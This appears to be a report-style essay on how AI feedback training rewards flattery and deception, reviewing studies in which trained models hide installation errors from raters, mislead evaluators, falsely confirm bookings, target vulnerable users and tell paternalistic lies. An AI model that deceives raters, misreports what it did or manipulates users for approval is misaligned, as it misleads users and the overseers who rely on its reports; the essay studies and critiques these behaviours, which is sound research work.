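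A conjuring trick usually fails the test, because the astonishment stops when someone explains where the coin went, but that doesn't show that the trick was bad. A twist in a detective novel has the same problem. A fully informed reader knows who did it from the first page, so no twist could surprise her, and a standard based on her own reaction would count every twist as a failure.

Railton's adviser can handle these cases. The informed reader isn't surprised by the ending, but she can still want her ignorant self to read the book without spoilers. So we can ask whether she is glad that she didn't know the ending earlier, rather than whether it still surprises her. Most people are glad that they didn't know the ending of a good detective novel, but not that they didn't know a painting they paid for was forged.

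Placebos are more complicated. A patient takes a sugar pill that she believes is a painkiller, and her pain eases. Schmidt and colleagues compare the effect of a wine's price to this, noting that one brain region involved in the price effect overlaps with a region that was active when people took a fake anti-anxiety drug. The patient's relief is real, because relieving a felt pain just means making it hurt less. But any other pill would have worked as well if she had believed in it, so her relief is not evidence that this pill is a good painkiller. She may be glad of the deception afterwards, unless the relief made her put off treatment for something serious. Some patients have also reported relief in trials where doctors told them the pills contained no drug, so a placebo can occasionally pass the survival test.

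### Agreeing to be fooled

People who buy tickets to a magic show know that the conjuror will mislead them, and roughly what about. Their false belief about which hand holds the coin is therefore a proper condition for judging the trick, as daylight is for judging the colour of a car. A medium might use the same methods, just as skilfully, to convince a widow that her dead husband is speaking to her, and she may react more strongly than anyone at the show. But she came for the truth about her husband, and her comfort depends on a falsehood she never agreed to believe.

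Consent covers only what a person has agreed to. A spectator who lets a magician fool her about a card hasn't agreed to let him keep her watch. Consent also doesn't make the reaction evidence about anything else. A user can ask a chatbot to praise her poem however bad it is, and enjoy the praise as a performance, but the praise won't help her decide whether to send the poem to a magazine.

Some deceptions also stop working once a person agrees to them. A man who asks a friend to put a false price on tonight's wine has no reason to expect it to taste better. If he asks the friend to do it on some unspecified evening in the next year, he might enjoy the wine more and be glad about it afterwards. He would have chosen the extra pleasure, but it still wouldn't make the wine better. Someone employed to rate an AI system's answers has made no such arrangement, so if the system learns to deceive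 her, her approval is a mistake.

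## When is influencing the judge a success, and when a failure?

A mistaken approval raises a training score as much as a correct one. Whether the developer should be pleased with the approval depends on whose reaction defines quality, and under what conditions. We can show this by putting numbers on the goldfish poem example.

Suppose a chatbot can send the user poem A alone, a different poem B with a compliment on her imagination, or poem A with a true note about its metre. These invented ratings are out of 7:

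| What the chatbot sends | As she meets it | In normal conditions | If she were informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Poem B with a compliment | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Poem A with a note | 5.5 | 5.0 or 5.5 | 5.5 |

B wins under the actual-user standard. It comes last under the normal-conditions standard, where the winner depends on whether normal reading can include a note. A with the note wins if it can; otherwise the two versions of A tie at 5.0. The two versions also tie under the informed-responder standard, at 5.5, because an informed reader already knows what the note contains. The table omits an ideal observer's rating because it would depend on the tastes we gave the observer.

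A developer who trains on the first column will get a chatbot that sends B, which raises approval by one point over A alone but lowers the informed rating by one point. Adding the note to A also raises approval, by half a point, but nobody would call that manipulation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly says that persuasion can benefit people when it gives them good reasons to change their minds. The note brings the user's rating of A up to the one she would give if informed, whereas the compliment pushes her rating of B 1.5 points above her informed rating.

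The chatbot can flatter the user and still send A, the better poem by the normal and informed standards. If the compliment added 1.5 points to any poem, sending A with both the note and the compliment would score a perfect 7.0.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a similar gap mathematically. People who rate an AI agent often see only a log or a final message, so their feedback depends on what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues compare the true value of what happened, by the rater's own preferences, with the value she expects from what she sees:

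> overestimation = max(0, expected value − true value)

> underestimation = max(0, true value − expected value)

They call behaviour misleading if it increases either error, and informing if it reduces either. If we treat the informed rating as the true value, the user underestimates poem A by 0.5, overestimates poem B by 1.5, and rates A with the note exactly right.

In their main example, an agent installs software and can stop error messages from reaching the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the rater, a failure she can see −5, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to fix, and an untouched computer 0. Installation works half the time. When the log shows nothing, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing.

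| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × −5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × −6) = 0 | (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 0.1 × −6) = 2.7 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0.1 × −6 = −0.6 |

Training on her ratings will teach the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which means that the agent's policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does and also makes her overestimate its performance more. Honest reporting would look better to her only if she believed that more than five in six silent logs came from failures.

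Suspicious raters cause a different problem, which the paper calls *overjustification*. The agent reduces underestimation, but makes the true result worse in the process. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step. A three-page note on the metre of an eight-line poem would have the same fault.

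The main theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If the top-rated policy is worse than the truly best policy but gets higher ratings, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to that policy.

Lang and colleagues in effect use an informed-responder standard, since the true value is what the rater would assign if she saw everything. Their model leaves out the rater's moods, so it doesn't cover a compliment that cheers her up without changing her beliefs, although such a compliment can distort her ratings just as much.

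### When the answers could be checked

Someone can always insist that a flattered reader's reading of a poem is as good as any other. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, avoided this dispute by using tasks with right answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and experienced programmers had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct.

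| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, earlier ratings of such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. After the second kind of training, people misjudged 58.5% of the story answers, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that people wrote for them.

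Influencing the judges was a failure here on any view of quality. Which answer the story supports doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, and the judges wanted to be right, since Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct decisions. Even someone who accepts the actual-user standard for poems can say that these models became more persuasive without improving at the task.

It is less clear that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original paper's code had cut the stories very short. In about 86 to 88% of the examples, the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer from the part it received. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

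Chandna and colleagues then retrained a newer model in one of the three set-ups. They gave both models the full story and made some smaller corrections, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. So the original percentages are a poor guide to well-run training, but they fit Lang and colleagues' theory, because a judge who can't see the evidence can only reward what looks good.

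### Learning whom to mislead

Micah Carroll, one of these critics, had already co-written an early warning about training on users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots to earn approval from users simulated by other language models, which also supplied the ratings. The four settings were therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

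Within a few rounds of training, the chatbots learned harmful ways to please these users. In the booking setting, for example, when the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage whatever the user wanted to do, however harmful.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and mislead them, while treating the others properly. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with these users (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Average approval wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the chatbot was doing well with everyone under the actual-user standard.

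Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it replaced false confirmations with subtler discouragement, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the change.

Williams and colleagues wrote the weaknesses into the users' instructions, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, not how common they are. The researchers admit that the risky-choice setting was unrealistic, but think it plausible that a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies.

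Later work suggests that targeting depends on whether the chatbot can distinguish users by what they want. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of such users from none to half. Then they tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be at fault in half of these posts.

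For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model cleared 3 to 4 percentage points more of the writers at fault. It still distinguished writers at fault from those not at fault as well as before, but it cleared both more readily. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. The share of at-fault writers cleared rose 11 points among those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points among those who made no such request.

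When the simulated users stated their goals during training, the model adapted to those goals instead of becoming more lenient with everyone. It sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other users. Real users seldom say they want validation, so the general leniency may be the more relevant result. If it holds outside simulations, a user who wants honest criticism may get less of it because other users rewarded flattery.

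### What real users reward

Meta has trained a chatbot on users' reactions and tested it with real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the chatbot's messages users would mark with a heart. They compared three versions of the chatbot, trained with zero, moderate or high weight on this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

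| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data. The chatbot trained hardest on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when the user wasn't leaving. It also became more cheerful, which users may really have liked. Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000 messages.

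The needless goodbyes are probably a failure even under the actual-user standard, which concerns how people react. A heart is only a sign of a reaction. If goodbyes attract hearts because people usually give hearts at the end of a conversation, the chatbot can collect more of them without pleasing anyone more. The cheerfulness is harder to classify because it may have changed how people felt about the conversation as well as what they clicked.

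Approval can also rise mostly by fair means. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to write sales pitches that simulated customers would choose. They tested one of them on real people, who preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product also rose, from 2.28% to 2.60%. This increase is worrying, but even if every additional misleading pitch had won its comparison, it would explain only a small part of the gain. The rest must have come from other changes, such as clearer descriptions or more appealing language.

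Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for harmful influence, where the conversation could distort a user's beliefs or the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the chatbot. Severe risks to beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds received more thumbs-up than average.

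The study measured risk rather than actual harm, and people who want to be told what to do may be pleased when a chatbot tells them. However, some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, feeling that the words weren't their own. A thumbs-up records only their first reaction, though both reactions were real.

### What makes an influence manipulative?

The compliment, the false booking confirmation and the needless goodbye all raise ratings in doubtful ways, but they work differently. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) surveys definitions of manipulation and identifies four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive alone isn't enough to distinguish manipulation from help, because training on approval rewards a useful note as well as a compliment.

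Covertness means that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence her. The philosopher Daniel Susser and his colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't.

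The false booking confirmation is covert, since the user can't see that the tool failed. The compliment is harder to classify, because she can read it but may not know that it raises her opinion of the poem. Some users recognise that praise is insincere and warm to the chatbot anyway. They haven't accepted a reason, but nobody has forced them either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly treats covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

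Open attempts to influence people through their feelings are common too. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an AI judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of a model's replies about public policy when researchers explicitly steered the model towards them, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most frequent cues, and readers can usually see those. A supporter of the covertness account can answer that the *purpose* is still hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user doesn't know about.

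Other accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. This covers the compliment, which gives the user no reason to think better of the poem, and leaves out the note, which points to something in it. But it also seems to cover a frightening picture on a cigarette packet, which tells smokers nothing new but which many people find acceptable. It also has trouble with the false booking confirmation, because the user reasons sensibly from the false information the chatbot gave her. The philosopher Robert Noggle therefore lists trickery as a separate kind of account, alongside bypassing reason and applying pressure. Trickery doesn't require a false statement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a flight by telling you about real recent crashes.

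People also disagree about intent. Susser requires an intention to influence someone covertly. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, thinks it is enough to have an aim and be reckless about how one achieves it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether we can understand an AI system as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective. Such planning doesn't require human-like thought. One way to test for it is to change the effect and see whether the behaviour changes too.

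Williams and colleagues' chatbot seems to meet this description, since it gave different advice to otherwise similar users depending on who would reward it. Zhang and colleagues' model, when it couldn't see users' goals, is a weaker case because it sided with everyone more often, including people who had asked it not to. That looks more like a general tendency than a strategy, although its replies could be just as misleading. Baron's account might fit the developer better than the model. A company has an aim and is reckless about the means if it trains on clicks, knows that users may click on flattery, and doesn't check for it.

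Harm is the most disputed element in definitions of manipulation. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to change the form. Some people call this beneficial manipulation, while others think it does harm by bypassing people's deliberation. If manipulation is harmful by definition, we have to settle whether the default does harm before we can say whether it is manipulative. It seems better to ask separately how an influence works and whether it leaves anyone worse off.

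### Can manipulation lower quality under the actual-user standard?

If users' actual reactions settle how good a thing is, manipulation might seem unable to make it worse:

1. How good a thing is depends only on how users actually react to it.
2. Successful manipulation makes users react more favourably.
3. So successful manipulation can't make the thing worse, and usually makes it better.

For some qualities, changing people's reactions does change the quality itself. If a fashion house spreads false stories about celebrities who wear its coat, and people start treating the coat as fashionable, it is fashionable. Someone who thinks this also holds for poems can add that a flattered reader's pleasure is as real as anyone else's. Insisting that poem B only *seems* better to her brings in another standard.

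But premise 2 isn't always true. Manipulation may raise the recorded score without improving the reaction, as Meta's chatbot may have done with its goodbyes. It may also work by making people think less of something else. A chatbot that unfairly criticizes a rival's poem lowers that poem's quality under this standard, even if its own poem's quality rises.

Later reactions count as well. Suppose a traveller gives the chatbot 6 out of 7 on Monday for confirming her booking, then 1 out of 7 on Friday when she finds that she has no seat. Both are actual reactions, and their average is 3.5. The actual-user standard doesn't tell us to stop counting on Monday, although a developer who collects only immediate ratings does exactly that. (Asking users again later brings problems of its own.)

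So the claim holds only when manipulation improves every reaction that anyone ever has to a thing. In that case, manipulation can't lower the thing's quality under the actual-user standard. This follows from the definition, so no experiment could refute it. It is easy to accept for coats but strange for poems. It is absurd for advice, because a chatbot could improve its advice by making sure nobody found out how the advice turned out.

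### Can manipulation wrong someone without lowering quality?

Suppose two poems are equally good by every standard, and the chatbot's owner earns a fee if the user chooses the second. The user has told the chatbot that her father recently died, and it uses her grief to make the first poem feel like the wrong choice. She chooses the second, which is as good as the one she would otherwise have had.

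She still seems to have a complaint, though not about the poem. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that ethical traditions that value autonomy object to covert emotional steering because it risks treating a person as someone to manage, not as someone who can decide for herself. Contract law partly supports this, since a deceived buyer can usually cancel without proving a loss, but the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm.

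One reply is that we object to such behaviour only because it is dangerous. A chatbot that exploits grief will sooner or later leave someone worse off, so we have good reason to forbid this even when a particular user loses nothing. That explains why there should be a rule, but not why the chatbot's owner would owe that user an apology, as many people would think.

Another reply is that the chatbot did affect quality. It made the service worse, though not the poem, and a user who knew what it had done would rate the service lower. This is a fair point about chatbots as products, and it shows that we have to say what we are rating. Similarly, the user who receives poem A with both the note and the compliment has no complaint about the poem, but may have a small one about the service.

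Consent can remove the objection to being influenced, as it does at a magic show. Someone who asks a chatbot to push her to exercise may have no objection when it does. But someone who uses a chatbot to write poems hasn't thereby agreed to let it exploit her grief.

The user's later reaction can't settle whether a chatbot wronged her by steering her choice of poem. She may learn what happened and not mind, but a chatbot that can steer her choice may also be able to steer how she feels about having been steered. If her forgiveness were enough, a sufficiently skilful manipulator could never do wrong, because it could always obtain her forgiveness by the same means.

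## Can AI training and evaluation approximate a better-placed judge?

Ratings should be more reliable if people give them after seeing how a chatbot's advice turned out, because persuasion can't get a user onto a flight the chatbot never booked. If the chatbot can win her forgiveness, though, her second rating can be as unreliable as her first. Real outcomes also take time, and it would be wrong to let people act on bad advice just to collect better ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcomes instead.

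### Rating advice after the outcome

Their method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop:

1. A customer needs, for example, a TV with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the full details of three TVs, but she has to ask it about them.
2. She buys one of the TVs, or none.
3. A language model, called the world model, simulates the outcome, such as whether her TV turns out to have 8K.
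4. Knowing the outcomes, she compares this conversation with another and chooses the one that served her better.
5. Training adjusts the chatbot towards the kind of answer she prefers.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out step 3. During training, the customer was also a language model, and real people took part only in testing the finished chatbots.

Liang and colleagues define two values that a rating could reflect:

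> foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs, b(s | z)

> hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs, P(s)

Here s is the state of the world, z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and EU is how well she can expect to do, given both. Her state of mind matters in both formulas because it affects what she buys. In the first formula, it also determines how likely each state of the world seems, so a chatbot can raise the foresight value by misleading her. The world model in the second formula doesn't need the conversation as input.

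To measure how well customers really did, Liang and colleagues use a simple scale:

| What the customer does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product that fails her requirement | −1 |
| Buys a product that meets it | lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price she paid |

If the cheapest 8K TV costs $800 and she pays $1,000 for another one, her utility is 0.8.

Now suppose none of the three TVs has 8K. An honest chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing, and her utility is 0. A dishonest one says the cheapest TV has it. If she is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value of buying the TV is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = 0.8, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. If a world model includes the TV's specifications, the hindsight value it calculates is −1, so feedback after the outcome rewards honesty.

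Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate world model, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the simulated facts. That removes the incentive to distort the simulation, but errors in the simulation can still do harm. If the world model wrongly gave the TV a 70% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value of buying it would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training would again reward the chatbot for lying.

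When the researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate feedback, simulated customers became more satisfied while their true utility fell below zero. With hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results. The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of a newer model:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
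|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally happy with the two chatbots before they learned the outcome. A company that looked only at how happy people were at that point would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served its customers better.

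The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so it is closer to a comparison of ten pairs of scripts than of 200 conversations. Still, the hindsight version did consistently better across the scenarios, so a fluke is unlikely. Its immediate ratings also correlated with true utility, while the other version's did not. First impressions may therefore be decent evidence of utility as long as training hasn't taught the chatbot to exploit them.

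### What would hindsight be for a poem?

In the shop, the outcome is whether the TV has 8K, which doesn't depend on the customer's reaction. The researchers also told participants what to look for. A few facts about a poem are similarly independent of the reader's reaction, such as whether every sentence begins with g or whether the poem fits on a birthday card.

After someone reads a poem, most of what follows is more reactions. She rereads it a month later, or finds that a line has stuck in her head, or her niece laughs at the goldfish. To simulate hindsight, the world model would have to predict these reactions, with no table of specifications to correct it. If it had learned from readers who were flattered every time they read, it would predict that she'd still be delighted.

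Hindsight could at least supply facts about how the poem reached her. A developer could tell raters that the chatbot gives everyone the same compliment before asking them to rate the poem. This is the survival test, and it would remove some of the reward for flattery. The developer would still have to choose which facts to reveal, because some, such as the existence of forty other poems with the same rhythm, might lower the ratings without discrediting the original ones.

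### Talking before rating

Another way to improve a judge is to help her think before she rates anything. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this through conversation. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker gather apples on a grid where four workers each owned an orchard, and had to explain what would make its behaviour "respectful".

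The system first showed each person a varied set of examples to criticise. A language model guessed which features the person was relying on, such as whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The person could accept or reject these suggestions, and could revise her definition. The system then asked about the example it found hardest to classify, using this measure:

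> uncertainty = 1 − |probability of "respectful" − probability of "disrespectful"|

An example rated 55% likely to be respectful and 45% likely to be disrespectful scores 0.9, while one rated 95% and 5% scores 0.1. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new examples.

| Study | With reflective dialogue | Same method without it |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful farm workers (21 people) | 68% | 59% |
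| Dilemmas for a self-driving car (9 people) | 65% | 53% |

The figures show how accurately the system predicted each person's judgements. The farm figures are adjusted because one answer was more common than the other. With nine people, the second result is only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

This doesn't yet show that reflection made anyone a better judge. Everyone labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so the system was predicting opinions that the dialogue might have changed. It also had more of each person's words than the version without dialogue. Only seven people in the first study and one in the second revised their definitions, so much of the gain probably came from people explaining themselves better rather than from changing their minds. To separate the two, researchers could have people label examples before and after the dialogue and ask them later which labels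 they stand by.

In interviews, several people said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect involves. A good suggestion can remove a limiting factor by pointing out something a person had overlooked. But if the language model's suggestions lean towards certain ideas of respect, they can also shape the person's answers, so that the system learns the model's standard as hers. Randomly assigning people different sets of suggestions would show how much their definitions depend on the suggestions.

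The first study also gives a reason to keep each person's judgements separate. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people used the same set. When Blair and colleagues trained a simple model on everyone's pooled labels, it was 48% accurate, no better than guessing. A separate model for each person reached 59%. In the car study, where people agreed more, the pooled model reached 77% and the individual ones 79%, both well above the dialogue system's accuracy. But those models had 30 labelled examples from each person, while the dialogue system had six.

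### Which later self has authority?

Conversations with a chatbot can go on for years, and the person who looks back on them may want different things from the person who began. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several limits on how an AI system may change what people want. One of them is *reflective endorsement*:

> D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole history of the interaction and θ_T is what the person wants when it ends, at time T. D measures how strongly she would then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will allow. Kanwal and Tran have not tested this mathematical sketch in an experiment.

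Much depends on the choice of T. Suppose a reader who likes ballads asks a chatbot to teach her to enjoy Milton. After a month she is bored and wishes she hadn't started. After a year she is glad she did. After ten years she finds most ballads painful and misses enjoying them. The lessons fail the test at one month, pass it at one year, and might fail again at ten. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest that we could instead require endorsement over a period of time.

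The last self is also the one the system has had longest to influence. If a chatbot spent a year flattering the reader until she only enjoyed poems about herself, she might endorse everything it had done. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how far and how fast the system may move a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. If the baseline is no chatbot at all, this limit restricts the Milton lessons as much as the flattery. They suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, but then someone has to decide what a good tutor would have done.

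Their rule about beliefs separates the two cases better. It forbids the system from increasing factual errors that shape what a person wants. If the flattery worked by convincing the reader that editors would love her poems, it breaks the rule, while honest lessons about Milton don't.

Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter test from Micah Carroll and his colleagues, which accepts an influence only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. The test gives no later self special authority, but it would often favor doing nothing. For example, it could rule out the lessons if just one version of the reader preferred her ballads.

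A developer has better reason to defer to later ratings of advice than to later ratings of poems. People who rate advice later can know more about it than they did at first, just as a customer knows more about her new TV once she has switched it on than she did in the shop. A reader who rates a poem again later may differ from her earlier self only in taste.

### Whom the Model Spec tells a chatbot to satisfy

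On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

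OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the choice between a user's first reaction and her considered one. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, if a person might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help her think it over.

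However, OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. In this report's terms, it should use the informed-responder standard to work out what to tell the user, but leave the decision to her, even if she still wants to send the email after the warning.

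This use of an imagined judge avoids several of the problems with full-information theories. A wrong prediction by the model can do little harm, because the user can reject it. The prediction also doesn't have to cover everything she might learn, since one overlooked fact may be enough to make a warning useful. But the approach works less well when the model judges its own conduct. If the model flatters the user, for example, she can't reject its prediction of how she'd feel about that unless it mentions the flattery.

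Developers' and OpenAI's wishes count as well as the user's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model should treat instructions from developers and OpenAI with the same mixture of foresight and restraint.

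Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A harder case than the angry email would be a user who regrets every such email the next morning but insists each evening that tonight is different. The model has good evidence about what she will think tomorrow. It could remind her of the last three emails or offer to save a draft, but under OpenAI's rule her record doesn't entitle it to refuse on her behalf.

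Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's own document, with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. Someone still has to decide which traits are good, just as someone has to decide what makes Wright's judge "morally suitable".

### A floor instead of a better judge

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think that improving people's preferences is the wrong aim. They argue that even coherent, widely shared preferences can be harmful, so developers should hold AI systems to some fixed standards whatever people prefer. They call these standards a floor. It has one objective and three constraints:

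> maximise competence, subject to accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

| Part of the floor | What it is checked against |
|---|---|
| Competence | results, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers |
| Accuracy | the facts, for example through tests of forecasting |
| Honesty | the model's own estimate of what is true |
| Lawfulness | whether rules apply predictably and to everyone alike |

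None of these checks measures whether users approve. A model could give an accurate forecast that everybody hates. If the model can't satisfy the constraints and still do what the user wants, it can always refuse.

Kazeev and Phan accept that people say they want accuracy and honesty, but argue that people's ratings don't reliably reward these qualities, because a false answer that fits what someone already believes can feel right. They think asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false would only partly help, since existing beliefs can affect their answers to that question too.

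Some of their evidence for harmful preferences is weaker than they suggest. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections, but people who resent this practice may also say it is common. Better evidence from the same survey is that fewer than half of the people in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. Even so, someone who tolerates bribes may not want a chatbot that helps people pay them.

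The floor allows many differences. Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to adapt to a user's language and customs, and to different views on questions such as how much to rely on family in old age. They would let a model draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They also admit that the strictness of the honesty rule is a compromise, because people would abandon an assistant that lectured them whenever they asked for a sales pitch.

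### Lying for the user's own good

Approval is a poor guide, but Kazeev and Phan warn that training entirely on results would teach a different kind of dishonesty. People who overestimate their chances often try harder, so a system rewarded for results may learn to exaggerate. It could overstate how well a treatment works to get a patient to take it, or leave out facts so that someone gives up a hopeless business plan.

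Hindsight simulation has the same weakness if the reward depends only on the outcome. Suppose two TVs have 8K, one for $800 and one for $1,000, and the customer prefers the look of the more expensive one. If she buys it, her utility on Liang and colleagues' scale is 0.8. If the chatbot falsely tells her that the $1,000 TV doesn't have 8K, she buys the cheaper one and her utility is 1. The lie improves her score, partly because the scale gives no credit for looks. She might also rate the service highly, unless someone tells her about the lie.

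Subtracting points for dishonesty doesn't always solve this. Suppose 40% of beginners finish a marathon after honest encouragement and 55% do after the chatbot exaggerates their progress. With a penalty of 0.1 for lying, the exaggeration still scores higher, 0.45 to 0.40. A penalty of 0.2 would reverse this, but a lie that got more than 60% of beginners to finish would still score higher than honesty. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint, so the system may choose only among honest ways of encouraging the runner, however well a lie would work.

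They call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images, since one uses deception to win approval and the other uses it to get good results. A runner deceived by a chatbot has reason to complain even if she finishes and thanks it afterwards, because unlike the audience at a magic show, she never agreed to be fooled. She asked how her training was going, and she may have used the answer to decide whether to see a doctor about her knee.

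But paternalism doesn't always involve lying. Kazeev and Phan allow a model to choose its framing, emphasis and order of information, as an honest doctor would. Velleman's point about representing facts applies here. A chatbot steering a user away from her business plan can begin with the bankruptcy figures and mention the success stories last, without saying anything false. Kazeev and Phan do rule out strategically incomplete answers, but a complete answer can still lean heavily one way.

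A user may not want her chatbot to keep checking whether she has thought things through. OpenAI's rule about leaving decisions to users helps with this objection, and so would telling her which way the advice leans, but neither fully answers it. Someone who asks for a takeaway menu, for example, doesn't need to hear about her deeper commitments. How much a chatbot should interrupt probably depends on how much is at stake and how easily the user can undo the choice, and she should be able to tell it to stop.

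### Who sets the floor?

Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that their floor claims to apply to everyone but reflects one culture's values. They admit that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but they distinguish a standard's origin from what it measures. People can check a rain forecast against the weather, wherever the demand for accuracy came from, but they have no such check for a view about the proper roles of men and women.

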